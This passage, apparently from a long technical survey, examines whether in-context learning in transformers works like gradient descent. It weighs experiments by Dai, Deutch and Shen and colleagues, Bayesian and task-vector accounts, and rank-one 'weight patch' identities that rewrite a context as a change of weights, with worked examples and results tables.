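Dai and colleagues put more weight on finer comparisons. Of the queries that the smaller model got right only after fine-tuning, it also got 86% right with a prompt. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the prompted model was right on most queries anyway. On SST2 it answered 92.7% of all queries correctly and 91.8% of those that fine-tuning had put right. (A fairer baseline would be its accuracy on all the queries that it missed without examples.)

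For each query, they also measured how the prompt and fine-tuning each changed the output of every attention layer, and took the cosine between the two changes. A cosine of 1 means the changes point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The cosine averaged 0.19 for one model and 0.23 for the other, compared with almost exactly 0 when they replaced the fine-tuning change with a random one. The order of the example tokens by how much attention they received was also somewhat similar under the two methods. But a random change is an easy baseline to beat, because prompting and fine-tuning both made the models better at the same task, so their effects could point in roughly the same direction whatever the mechanism.

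Dai and colleagues' last piece of evidence was a modified form of attention. Gradient descent often works better with momentum, a running average of past gradients, so they added a running average of past values to attention. In a model with 350 million weights, this raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the change also makes recent tokens count for more, which helped language models in earlier work that Dai and colleagues cite, so the improvement is weak evidence that in-context learning works like gradient descent.

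Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison of activations on the smaller model and found two problems. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each attention output to length 1 before working out how much it had changed, and this can create similarity out of nothing. Suppose the original output z has length 1, and two procedures add random changes r and r′, each with a squared length of 3, at right angles to z and to each other. Both new vectors have length 2. After rescaling, the apparent changes are

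$$\frac{z + r}{2} - z = \frac{r - z}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{z + r'}{2} - z = \frac{r' - z}{2}$$

Both now contain −z, so their cosine is 1/4 even though r and r′ have nothing in common. That is higher than either average Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues left out the rescaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

The other problem was the baseline. Deutch and colleagues applied the same measures to an untrained model, which cannot learn from examples in its prompt, so any similarity it shows between prompting and fine-tuning must have some other cause. The table gives the corrected scores for five of the tasks. The attention scores are the inputs to the softmax, and the comparison is again between the changes that prompting and fine-tuning produce.

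| Task | Attention outputs, trained | Attention outputs, untrained | Attention scores, trained | Attention scores, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

For attention outputs, the untrained model does at least as well as the trained one on four tasks out of five. Deutch and colleagues conclude that untrained models score at least as high as trained ones. This is fair for the outputs but too strong for the attention scores, where the trained model is ahead on three tasks and far ahead on SST5. Still, only a few weak correlations in one model remain from the original evidence.

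Deutch and colleagues also give a structural reason to doubt the strong correspondence. In a forward pass, the computation at layer 5 can depend only on layers 1 to 4. In fine-tuning, the gradient for layer 5 also depends on every layer above it, because it measures how a change at layer 5 would affect the final output. That information isn't available when a forward pass reaches layer 5. So they tried a version of gradient descent without this dependence. It predicts the next token directly from each layer's output, calculates a separate loss for each prediction, and uses that loss to update only that layer. The similarity of attention outputs rose from 0.10 to 0.17, and that of attention scores from 0.27 to 0.34. They describe the results as mixed, since the scores are still low, and they couldn't rule out side effects such as the larger size of the updates.

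This objection doesn't apply to the inner-model version of the claim, because the gradient for a linear regression depends only on the examples and the current prediction, and a layer can have access to both.

### One set of new weights for every query

To test equivalence, one needs a definition of it. Shen and colleagues count a learning procedure as equivalent to in-context learning if it turns the examples into new weights such that

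F(weights, examples, query) = F(new weights, no examples, query)

for every query that belongs to the task. The new weights may depend on the examples and on their order, but not on the query. This is demanding, because a different set of weights for each query would be much easier to find and would not amount to having learned the task. It is also purely a condition on outputs. Two procedures that work quite differently inside could satisfy it, so passing the test would not prove that a forward pass contains gradient descent. Failing it does show that the particular kind of gradient descent under test is not equivalent.

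Several of their arguments concern the differences between the regression experiments and real models. Researchers trained the transformers in those experiments only on prompts that alternated inputs and outputs, then tested them on the same kind of prompt. A language model learns to predict text, and very little text looks like that. This is a good reason not to assume the regression results apply to language models, but it doesn't show that language models work differently. Text contains plenty of lists, tables and repeated formats, and training on them might produce some of the same mechanisms.

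Another argument concerns the number of zeros in the weight matrices. In von Oswald's construction, the key and query matrices keep the input and multiply everything else by zero. If a token vector has 4,096 numbers for the input and 4,096 for the target, each of these matrices has about 67 million entries, and all but 4,096 of them (more than 99.99%) are zero. Shen and colleagues counted the entries close to zero in LLaMA-7B, which has 4,096 numbers per token, and found a much smaller proportion.

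That comparison tests the wrong thing, because the zeros depend on the coordinates in which the network stores its information. A two-by-two matrix with a 1 in one corner and three zeros picks out the first coordinate of a vector. If the network stores the same information along axes turned by 45 degrees, the matrix for the same operation has 0.5 in all four places. A trained network's information need not line up with the axes, so a model that carried out the construction exactly could have no zeros at all. A rotation would not change the matrix's rank, which is the number of independent directions in its output, so a test could look for that instead.

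They also ask how a model would arrive at the projection matrix. In the construction, the matrix's size is η/N, so it varies with the number of examples. A fixed matrix can't vary this way, but a softmax can come close because it averages the values instead of adding them up. They also compared checkpoints of GPT-J between 310,000 and 380,000 steps of training. The weights kept changing, but in-context learning stayed about as good. They infer that many different sets of weights support in-context learning, so a proof about one set is not enough. But many sets of weights can also run the same algorithm, as the rotation example shows.

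Shen and colleagues' direct comparison is more informative. They gave LLaMA-7B one, two, four or eight examples from each of four classification tasks, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer, where the inner model might be. The ten most probable next tokens overlapped less between the prompted and fine-tuned models than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Prompting was also generally more accurate and improved faster with each added example. On AGNews, a set of news stories in four categories, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%.

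This is strong evidence against simply equating prompting with ordinary fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against gradient descent in general. In the same study, most pairs of models fine-tuned with different learning rates and stopping points also shared few of their top ten tokens, so low overlap doesn't show that two models learned by different methods. The value-matrix experiments also don't test the regression version of the claim, in which the inner weights exist only in the activations and the loss is the inner model's error on the examples. Those experiments instead fine-tuned a value matrix to predict text better.

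### What the order of the examples shows

Shen and colleagues also argue that plain gradient descent is not equivalent to in-context learning, because equivalent procedures must, by definition, respond in the same way when the examples are reordered. Plain gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples before each update, so their order makes no difference, but language models are sensitive to order.

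They measured sensitivity to example order with LLaMA-7B on AGNews, using 10 random orderings of 8 examples. For each possible next token, they calculated how much its probability varied between orderings, then combined the results across the vocabulary. In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than gradient descent was. Qwen-7B and GPT-J gave similar results.

Deutch and colleagues reply that the difficulty disappears if gradient descent takes the examples one at a time, as the fine-tuning by Dai and colleagues did. A small case shows how. Suppose the prompt contains two conflicting pairs, (1, 2) and (1, 4), and that the inner model y = wx starts at w = 0. Each example moves w half of the way towards the value that would fit it:

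| Method | w after the first step | w after the second step |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), then (1, 4) | 1 | 2.5 |
| (1, 4), then (1, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Both at once, in either order | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The step-by-step version is also more natural for a language model, because tokens can't attend to later ones, so the processing of the first example can't depend on the last. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports theoretical work which found that, under this restriction, the regression construction becomes *online* gradient descent, which updates after each example. Its step size never shrinks, so it may not converge on the best solution, and the order of the examples can matter.

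Shen and colleagues also tested stochastic gradient descent and Adam, two standard methods that update on small batches, with batches of one, two and four examples. In-context learning was still clearly more sensitive to the order of the examples. However, they trained for up to 200 passes through the eight examples, measuring every 20 passes, and the order sensitivity of these methods fell as training went on. A forward pass goes through its prompt only once, so the proper comparison would be a single training pass with a fairly large step size, where order should matter most. Their results count against the idea that in-context learning works like full-batch gradient descent or long training with small batches, but leave open whether it works like a single pass.

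The same argument also counts against the rival account that in-context learning is Bayesian inference. A Bayesian who treats the examples as independent samples of one task multiplies their likelihoods, and the product is the same in any order. A language model whose predictions depend on the order of the examples can't be doing exactly that either.

### Tests from 2024 to 2026

Later experiments have asked whether in-context learning has particular features of gradient descent, such as updates whose size depends on the size of the error, instead of looking for an exact match. Psycholinguists test for this feature in people using structural priming, in which someone who has just read "the girl gave the boy a book" becomes slightly more likely to use the same structure in the next sentence, and less likely to write "gave a book to the boy". If priming comes from leftover activation, it shouldn't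 matter how surprising the first sentence was. If it comes from learning from errors, a structure that is unusual for its verb should have a larger effect. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) sets out these two predictions and adds that both mechanisms may operate together.

Language models show a larger priming effect for unusual structures. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) found this for structures that are rare with a given verb. According to a summary in Narnoli and Surdeanu's *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026), Zhou and colleagues (2025) also found the effect and interpreted it as a sign of error-driven learning like gradient descent.

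The result is evidence against simple copying, but it can't distinguish gradient descent from Bayesian updating. Suppose a learner gives a structure a probability of 0.9 after one verb and 0.2 after another, and then sees the structure once with each verb. An error-driven learner that corrects a tenth of each error raises the probabilities by 0.01 and 0.08. A Bayesian learner whose prior counts as much as nine earlier observations raises them by the same amounts.

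Narnoli and Surdeanu compared three language models with two simple classifiers on six text-classification tasks, giving all of them the same examples. One classifier was logistic regression, fitted by gradient descent. The other, k-nearest neighbours, takes a vote among the examples most similar to the query. On three tasks, the language models had nearly the same accuracy as the classifiers and often gave the same answers. The language models agreed slightly more with nearest neighbours than with logistic regression, which Narnoli and Surdeanu read as evidence that attention works more like a vote than like gradient descent.

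One step of gradient descent from zero is also a kind of vote, the kernel smoothing that von Oswald and colleagues recognised in their single layer. Agreement with nearest neighbours is therefore stronger evidence against a long run of gradient descent than against a single step. The disagreements on the other three tasks are more informative. With ten examples from SST2, both classifiers were right on just over 70% of queries, while GPT-4o-mini was right on 92%. The gap tended to appear where the examples had little to do with the query, most likely because the language model could already recognise a favourable review and the prompt only had to indicate that this was the task.

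*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) extends the correspondence to prompts that contain earlier answers with scores. Kaneko and Baldwin construct attention weights that combine the answers in proportion to their scores, as policy-gradient methods do in reinforcement learning. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In several language models, they found that attention followed the scores and outputs moved towards the high-scoring answers. Any model that can use scores sensibly would do much the same, so the experiments support the correspondence but don't rule out other explanations.

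The work on regression transformers found an inner model, with its errors and step size, inside the network, but none of these experiments has found one in a model trained on text. Most of the experiments use small models, and the named models date from 2024 or earlier. *Beyond the Black Box* still describes the mechanism as an open question.

### What else the examples could be doing

The main alternative starts from what the model already knows. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* describes the theory of Xie and colleagues, in which training on text teaches a model many latent concepts, such as sentiment classification, and a prompt helps it to "locate" the right one. This is implicit Bayesian inference. The model's prediction is an average over the tasks that the prompt might be demonstrating, each with its probability given the examples:

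$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{examples}, \text{query}) = \sum_{\text{tasks}} p(\text{answer} \mid \text{query}, \text{task})\; p(\text{task} \mid \text{examples})$$

In the tripling prompt, the pair 1 → 3 fits both "multiply by 3" and "add 2". If the two rules were equally likely beforehand, they remain equally likely, and the query 4 should give 12 or 6 with equal probability. The pair 2 → 6 then rules out "add 2", so the answer becomes 12. Gradient descent on y = wx would instead pass through intermediate values of w that match neither rule.

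On this account, every part of a prompt can help to identify the task, including its format and the kind of text in it, as well as the link between inputs and labels. This explains why replacing the labels in the examples with random ones did not dramatically reduce performance in a 2022 experiment, cited in the related-work section of *Learning without training* (2025). The result is hard to explain as gradient descent, because a procedure that fits the labels should learn nonsense from random ones. A model that only needs to recognise the task as sentiment classification can still do so from the reviews and the words "positive" and "negative". If the account is right, in-context learning should also depend heavily on which tasks occurred in training.

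Liu, Tang and Huang (2026) develop a related theory in *A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling*. Training fixes a family of possible rules, and the examples affect only the estimate of a parameter that selects one of them. When the number of examples n is large, the expected error falls in proportion to 1/n. The result is purely mathematical and assumes that the true rule is in the family.

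Other accounts focus on particular parts of the network. An *induction head* is an attention head that looks for an earlier place in the text that resembles the present one and raises the probability of whatever came next there. After "Mr Dursley … Mr", it makes "Dursley" more likely. In the tripling prompt, such literal copying would give 3 or 6, the numbers that followed the earlier arrows. Induction heads can explain the answer 12 only if they match more abstractly or other parts of the network help. If these accounts are right, disabling induction heads should impair in-context learning.

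A *task vector*, or function vector, is an activation that represents the task as a whole. On this view, the model compresses the examples into a vector, which then steers how it handles the query. If so, inserting the vector from a prompt with examples into a forward pass without any should make the model perform the task. *When Context Sticks* (2026) cites Yin and Steinhardt's comparison of induction heads with the heads that carry function vectors. In larger models, learning from a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, and induction heads may develop into these during training.

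The most precise recent evidence of this kind comes from *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). They reasoned that if the tasks in a family differ in only a few respects, a model needs only a few numbers to represent which task it has been given. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts whose examples all showed the same relation between facts, and corrupted prompts whose examples did not. They then copied part of the activations from an uncorrupted prompt into the forward pass on a corrupted one. Copying a subspace with 68 to 73 of the activation vector's 4,096 dimensions restored 78.8% of the accuracy lost to the corruption, while copying the remaining dimensions restored none. When they copied the subspace from a prompt about a different relation, the model's answers tended to follow that relation instead.

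This is better evidence than a correlation, because Tang and colleagues changed the activations and observed the effect. Random subspaces of the same size had very little effect, and results were similar for Qwen2.5-7B and for a cross-lingual task. But the experiment locates the result of in-context learning and does not show how the model computed it. Gradient descent, Bayesian inference and a lookup could all produce the same seventy numbers. The tasks were also designed to share a simple structure, and Tang and colleagues do not claim to have found the whole circuit.

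### Which accounts can be true together

Many of these theories address different questions. Bayesian inference specifies which answer a learner should produce from its prior and the examples. Gradient descent is a way to calculate answers. A task vector is where a network might store the result, and an attention head is a component that might do part of the calculation.

In linear regression the connection is exact. Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and suppose that the weight w has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1 and that the outputs contain noise with variance 1. By Bayes's rule, the expected value of w after seeing the pairs is 10/6, or about 1.67. The same number minimises the loss in ridge regression:

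$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(w - 2)^2 + (2w - 4)^2\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}w^2, \qquad L'(w) = 6w - 10$$

With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent on this loss moves w from 0 to 1, then to 1.4, 1.56 and on towards 1.67. A network that took these steps through enough layers would give the Bayesian answer by gradient descent. Tang and colleagues prove that, in their concept subspace, the mean of the Bayesian posterior likewise coincides with ridge regression on the few coordinates that matter. Evidence that a model's answers look Bayesian is therefore not evidence against gradient descent, or vice versa.

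Researchers disagree about how much a model learns from the examples in its prompt and how much it just recognises a task it already knows. If it only recognises the task, the labels should matter little, and no number of examples should teach it an unfamiliar rule. If it learns from the examples, wrong labels should do harm, and it should be able to learn unfamiliar rules. Language models do some of both, since random labels do surprisingly little harm on familiar classification tasks, but Zekri and colleagues' models learned the transition probabilities of arbitrary Markov chains, which they are very unlikely to have seen in training. The same network may well use different mechanisms for a prompt about film reviews and a prompt of random numbers, so an experiment on one can't show how language models learn from context in general.

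## Rewriting a context as a change of weights

However a language model learns from its context, a change to its weights can have the same effect for a single query. With this change, called a *weight patch*, the model gives the same output without some context as the original weights give with it. A short formula gives the patch. *Learning without training*, which Benoit Dherin and colleagues at Google Research released in 2025 and later revised, proves this for transformers with ordinary softmax attention and for any prompt, with or without examples.

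### A patch for one query

In a single transformer layer, attention produces a vector at the query, and the feed-forward layer starts by multiplying that vector by a weight matrix, W. This description leaves out, for now, the layer's skip connections, which carry a vector around a step and add it back afterwards. If attention produces a when the query stands alone and a + δ when the context comes first, then the feed-forward layer starts by computing Wa without the context and W(a + δ) with it.

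Everything after this multiplication depends on the context only through its result. To get the same output without the context, it is enough to find a patch ΔW such that

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W(a + \delta), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \Delta W\,a = W\delta$$

Many matrices satisfy this condition. Dherin and colleagues choose

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{|a|^2}$$

which works because aᵀa equals |a|², so multiplying the patch by a leaves Wδ. They prove that this is the smallest solution, measured by the sum of its squared entries, and that it doesn't change what W does to vectors perpendicular to a. The formula fails only if a is zero. It can also remove just part of a context, in which case a is the attention output with the rest still in place.

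For example, let W be the identity matrix, and take a query whose attention output is (1, 0) on its own and (1, 2) with the context. Then δ is (0, 2), and the patch is

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The patched matrix W + ΔW maps (1, 0) to (1, 2), so the rest of the layer gets the same input as it would with the context.

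A column multiplied by a row is a matrix of *rank one*, which means that its outputs all lie along one line. A patch that has to be right for only one input can always have rank one. The rank here comes from having a single query, and would be the same for a context of three words or three hundred pages. Dherin and colleagues nevertheless find it suggestive, because researchers who edit facts in language models also use rank-one changes, and they speculate that such matrices may be central to how these models process information.

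The formula also does not require δ to come from a context. Using δ = (−8, 40) in the formula makes the layer treat (1, 0) as (−7, 40), even if no prompt could produce that vector.

### Why different queries need different patches

Now take a second query, whose attention output is (0, 1) on its own and (3, 1) with the same context. Its patch is

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

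The first patch does nothing for this query, and the second does nothing for the first. In this case a single matrix can serve both, because the two vectors are perpendicular and the patches can simply be added:

$$W + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a third query is (1, 1) and the context turns it into (2, 2). No single matrix can give the right results for all three queries, because a matrix always sends the sum of two vectors to the sum of their results. Any matrix that is right for the first two queries must therefore send their sum, (1, 1), to (1, 2) + (3, 1) = (4, 3). A patch with 0.5 in all four places works for the third query, but it would send the first query to (1.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 2).

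With W the identity, one patch can work for a set of queries only if δ is a linear function of a across the set. Softmax attention does not guarantee this. How much attention each context token gets depends on the query, so a query halfway between two others may draw on different tokens from either of them.

The identity therefore does not meet Shen and colleagues' definition of equivalence, which requires the same new weights for every query in the task. Dherin and colleagues accept this and conclude that a single fixed update cannot, in general, represent a context exactly. In *When Thoughts Become Memory*, Chlon and Huang (2026) similarly write the key-value cache exactly as a change of weights, but its step sizes depend on the query.

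This also limits what a patch can be used for. Each token the model generates is a new query and needs a new patch. The formula also contains δ, so calculating the patch that makes the context unnecessary requires first running attention over that context. Dherin and colleagues state that the hardware never carries out the patched computation. They call the weight update implicit because the ordinary forward pass gives the same output.

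### How much gradient descent is left

Dherin and colleagues also describe the patches as a learning process. Suppose the context consists of tokens c₁, …, c_n. Let W₀ be the original matrix, W₁ the matrix patched for c₁ alone, W₂ the matrix patched for c₁ and c₂, and so on. They show that the change from each matrix to the next is a step of gradient descent, with a step size of 1/|a|² and a loss that differs from token to token.

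In their revised paper they add that this form is a matter of algebra. Any sequence of weights can be written as gradient descent if the loss may change at every step, even if no quantity improves along the way. Suppose a single weight goes from 0 to 5, then to −3, then to 40. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 produces these jumps if the losses for the three steps are −5w, 8w and −43w. Their slopes are −5, 8 and −43, and each step subtracts the slope from the weight.

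The paper's appendix contains a second learning process for the same forward pass. Here the tokens leave the front of the prompt one at a time, and each patch makes up for the token that has just gone. Suppose that W₀ is the identity, and that the attention output is (1, 0) for the query alone, (1, 1) with c₂ before it and (1, 2) with both tokens. The two processes end with these matrices:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

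Both matrices correctly send (1, 0) to (1, 2), but they would give different outputs for other queries. If the model had changed its weights as it read, one of these matrices would be the one it had actually reached. Since the weights never change, choosing between the matrices is only choosing how to describe what the model does.

Dherin and colleagues instead see the substance of their result in the structure of each step. A step measures how much the next token changes the attention output at the query, so a token that makes no difference produces no update. This property is sensible, but it follows directly from how they define the patches and would hold for a network with random weights.

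The result says more when attention is linear and the weights are chosen well. Dherin and colleagues adapt the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, in which each example is a token (x_i, y_i) and the query is (x, 0). A single row of weights, W = (ω₀, −1), turns the attention output into a prediction, where ω₀ is the inner model's starting weight. The value of each example is the token itself, its key is −ηx_i, and the query vector is x. Attention adds the examples' contributions to the query's own value, so that

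$$a = (x,\, 0), \qquad \delta = -\eta\sum_{i}(x_i,\, y_i)\,x_i x, \qquad W\delta = -\eta\sum_{i}(\omega_0 x_i - y_i)\,x_i x$$

In the last expression, the factor in front of x is a step of gradient descent on the squared errors of the examples.

With the doubling pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), ω₀ = 0 and η = 0.05, the query 3 has a = (3, 0) and δ = (−0.75, −1.5). Then Wδ is 1.5 and the patch is

$$\Delta W = \frac{1.5 \times (3,\, 0)}{9} = (0.5,\, 0)$$

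The 0.5 is the inner model's weight after its first step. In the earlier calculation it appeared only in how the output varied with the query, but here it is an entry in the patched matrix. A query of 10 gives the same patch, since Wδ is then 5 and 5 × (10, 0)/100 = (0.5, 0).

When each input has several numbers, the minimal patches for different queries differ, because each contains only the part of the gradient step that lies along its own query. But one matrix containing the whole step works for every query, because δ is now a linear function of a, unlike in the previous example. For regression queries in this network, this single change of weights depends on the errors and reduces a loss related to the task. These properties come from linear attention and weights chosen for the purpose, not from the general identity. As with the original construction, the argument shows only that such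 weights exist.

### Tests on regression models

The identity is exact, but computers round numbers, and rounding errors could build up over many layers. Dherin and colleagues checked this with a 10-layer transformer that had skip connections and layer normalisation and was trained on linear regression. On 100 test tasks, the layer outputs in the ordinary and patched forward passes differed by about a millionth on average.

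Another experiment compared the patches with fine-tuning. The researchers gave a trained one-layer transformer a prompt with a growing number of examples, each with two input numbers and one output, and calculated the patch at each length. They also fine-tuned the matrix W on the same examples, one at a time, with a step size tuned for the task. The error on the query fell similarly under both methods, and the two kinds of weight update pointed in similar directions.

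A patched model gives the same answers as the prompted model by definition, so its error curve is the model's in-context learning curve. The match in errors is therefore between in-context learning and fine-tuning, and doesn't depend on patches. The alignment of the updates is more interesting, since the identity doesn't guarantee it. But the network had been trained for precisely this task, and with two input numbers, useful updates can differ in few directions. Deutch and colleagues found that an untrained model produced much of the similarity in an earlier comparison of this kind, so the same control would be useful here.

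Dherin and colleagues also replaced attention with a recurrent network of similar size. The patches for the attention model changed less and less as the context grew, while those for the recurrent model kept fluctuating. The researchers think this explains why standard recurrent networks are worse at learning in context. It could equally be a restatement of that fact, because a patch reproduces whatever the network does, so if the network's answers do not stabilize, its patches will not either.

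This experiment also limits what the identity can explain. The theorem holds for the recurrent network as well as the transformer, and before training as well as after, so it can't by itself explain why one network learns well from a prompt and another doesn't. An abstract on Google Research's page for the paper suggests that the mechanism may be the reason language models can learn in context. The revised version says only that it may help explain this, which is easier to defend. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) still lists the implicit update among explanations of in-context learning, beside Bayesian inference and induction heads. But the other accounts predict which answers a model will give or which of its parts matter, while the patch formula is compatible with all of them and would also hold for a model that learned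 nothing.

### Skip connections and current designs

A real transformer layer needs a second patch because its skip connection carries the attention output around the feed-forward layer and adds it to the final result. In the example with W the identity, patching W corrects the feed-forward layer's output, but the skip connection still carries (1, 0) where it should carry (1, 2). If the layer ends by adding a fixed vector of weights, called a bias, then adding the difference, δ = (0, 2), to that bias corrects the final result. With both patches, each layer passes on exactly what it would have passed on with the context, so the same procedure can be repeated through the whole stack.

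The original treatment of skip connections didn't quite match the standard design, in which the feed-forward layer receives the token's own vector as well as the attention output. Innocenti and Achour correct this in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (December 2025) and add the layer normalisation that comes before each step. They tested their formula on five-layer transformers trained on regression, and it matched the models' outputs at every layer.

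Innocenti and Achour also extend the result from the last token to any position in the prompt. In their theorem, the patched layer receives only the query but reproduces the original layer's output at any chosen position. Each position needs a different patch, which must make up for both the missing context and the difference between the query token and the token at that position. The method can therefore turn the output for one token into the output for another, and removing a context is only one use of it. They note that their analysis covers only a single step of generation.

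Many current models have no biases, which leaves the second patch without a home. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, solved this for Gemma, Google's family of open models. Gemma's feed-forward layer begins with two matrices instead of one, and each gets a rank-one patch of the usual form. The layer ends with a normalisation that multiplies every number in the output by its own trained scale. Changing the scales can supply the missing δ. If the output before scaling is h, each scale has to change by

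$$\Delta m_j = \frac{\delta_j}{h_j}$$

For δ = (0, 2) and h = (0.5, 0.1), the second scale goes up by 20. If the second entry of h were 0.001, the scale would have to go up by 2,000, and if that entry were zero, no scale would work. This is a problem in practice because language models often compute with only two or three significant digits. Goldwaser and colleagues therefore devised a more stable version, in which another matrix in the feed-forward layer makes up most of the difference and the scales correct only the rest.

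The researchers tested the method on Gemma 3 1B, a model with about a billion weights. One prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. For each token of the answer, they first ran the original model on the prompt and everything generated so far, recorded the output of every layer, and calculated a new set of patches from these outputs. The patched model then predicted the next token without the prompt or any other context.

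With 32-bit numbers, the model with changed weights chose the same token as the original model every time. With the less precise 16-bit bfloat16, it agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and the stable version of the method raised this to 100%. The method also worked on a larger Gemma model with an image in its context. Falcon-7B, which has no normalisation at the end of the feed-forward layer, matched perfectly even in bfloat16.

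This is strong evidence that the mathematics applies to real language models despite their rounding errors. Because each patch came from a run in which the original model had already used the prompt, the result is not evidence that the models learn by changing weights. Goldwaser and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of limitations. Elsewhere they describe the patches as more than a rearrangement of the algebra because they can be written as gradient steps. But the losses for those steps are again linear ones made to fit them, so the point about arbitrary sequences applies here too.

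The general theorem shows that the result depends little on what a context is. A patch exists whenever a change in the weights at the start of the feed-forward layer can reproduce the effect of any change in the layer's input, and a change in the weights at the end can add any vector to its output. Most well-known designs meet both conditions, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and so do models that divide the feed-forward layer among several "experts".

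A design could fail the second condition if it ended with a normalisation with fixed scales. This would limit the length of every output, so no change of weights could add a very long δ. Goldwaser and colleagues know of no real model built this way.

Infinitely many patches would give the same output. In theory, patching only the last layer could reproduce the effect of the whole context, although this caused numerical problems in the paper's tests. The identity therefore gives no reason to think a context's effect is located in the particular weights a patch changes.

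### Fitting one patch to many queries

A patch would be more useful if it worked for queries that nobody had prepared it for. Since no exact patch of this kind exists in general, Dherin and colleagues look for the best compromise. They take K queries, calculate a and δ for each, and choose the single matrix M that minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|M a_k - W\delta_k\right|^2$$

For the three queries that no single matrix could serve, this gives

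$$M = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} -2 & 7 \\ 5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The patched matrix then sends (1, 0) to about (0.33, 1.67) instead of (1, 2), (0, 1) to (2.33, 0.67) instead of (3, 1), and (1, 1) to (2.67, 2.33) instead of (2, 2). The outputs for all three queries are now off by the same amount, whereas adding the first two patches gave exact outputs for two queries and a bad one for the third.

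Dherin and colleagues tried this on a one-layer regression transformer, fitting the patch on between 1 and 100 queries and testing it on 100 others. When fitted on few queries, the patch worked well on those but badly on the test queries. With more queries, this gap closed, and the patched model came close to the accuracy of the model with the full context. This setting is favourable because the right answer is a linear function of two numbers, and the linear-attention case shows that one patch can be exact for such a function. Finding a single patch that works across queries might be harder for language.

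Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, tested static patches on the billion-weight Gemma 3 model. They ran the model on a set of inputs with and without an instruction such as "translate from French". They then went through the layers in order, fitting one matrix and one vector at each layer to the differences the instruction made. They repeated this over batches of inputs, moving the weights only part of the way each time and penalising large changes.

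The fitted vector is the average of δ over the inputs. Researchers already add such averages to a language model's activations to steer its behaviour, and Mazzawi and colleagues offer the formula as a reason why this works.

| Task | Accuracy with the instruction | Accuracy with the patch alone |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
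| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Recalling 8 invented facts | 100% | 99% |
| Recalling 32 invented facts | 100% | 91% |

Ten examples were enough for the arithmetic tasks. In another test, the instruction was to rewrite toxic sentences politely. The patched model's output was toxic about as often as the prompted model's (6.2% and 6.7%), but it preserved the meaning less well.

Mazzawi and colleagues describe the results for translation and capitals as highly comparable to full prompting, which is fair for translation but not for capitals, where the patch lost more than a third of the accuracy. The results on invented facts are also more fragile than they look in the table, because accuracy fell sharply when the question used a different template from the ones in the fitting data. An instruction in the prompt doesn't normally have this weakness, since the model can apply it however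 the question is phrased.

The procedure also differs somewhat from the identity that inspired it. It needs training inputs, a step size and a penalty against overfitting, and it produces lasting new weights that may work badly on unfamiliar inputs. In these respects it resembles fine-tuning, with the prompted model's activations as the targets. *PatchKV* (2026) uses a similar fit to restore some of what a long context loses when software compresses its key-value cache. The patch works alongside the compressed context, so it doesn't have to replace the context entirely.

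### An exact conversion with linear attention

Transformers with linear attention allow an exact conversion that works for every later input. *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that linear attention uses the context tokens only through a sum. In the dual form of attention, a context with keys k_i and values v_i adds Sq to the output for a query vector q, where S is the sum of the matrices v_i k_iᵀ and doesn't depend on the query. In the doubling example, with the inputs as keys and the targets as values, S is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10, so the context adds 10q for every query.

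Changing the layer's existing key and value matrices cannot reproduce this extra term for all inputs. Suppose that the vectors of all the later tokens are zero. Their keys and values are then zero too, whatever the matrices are, and so is the sum of their products. With the original context, the sum would have been S.

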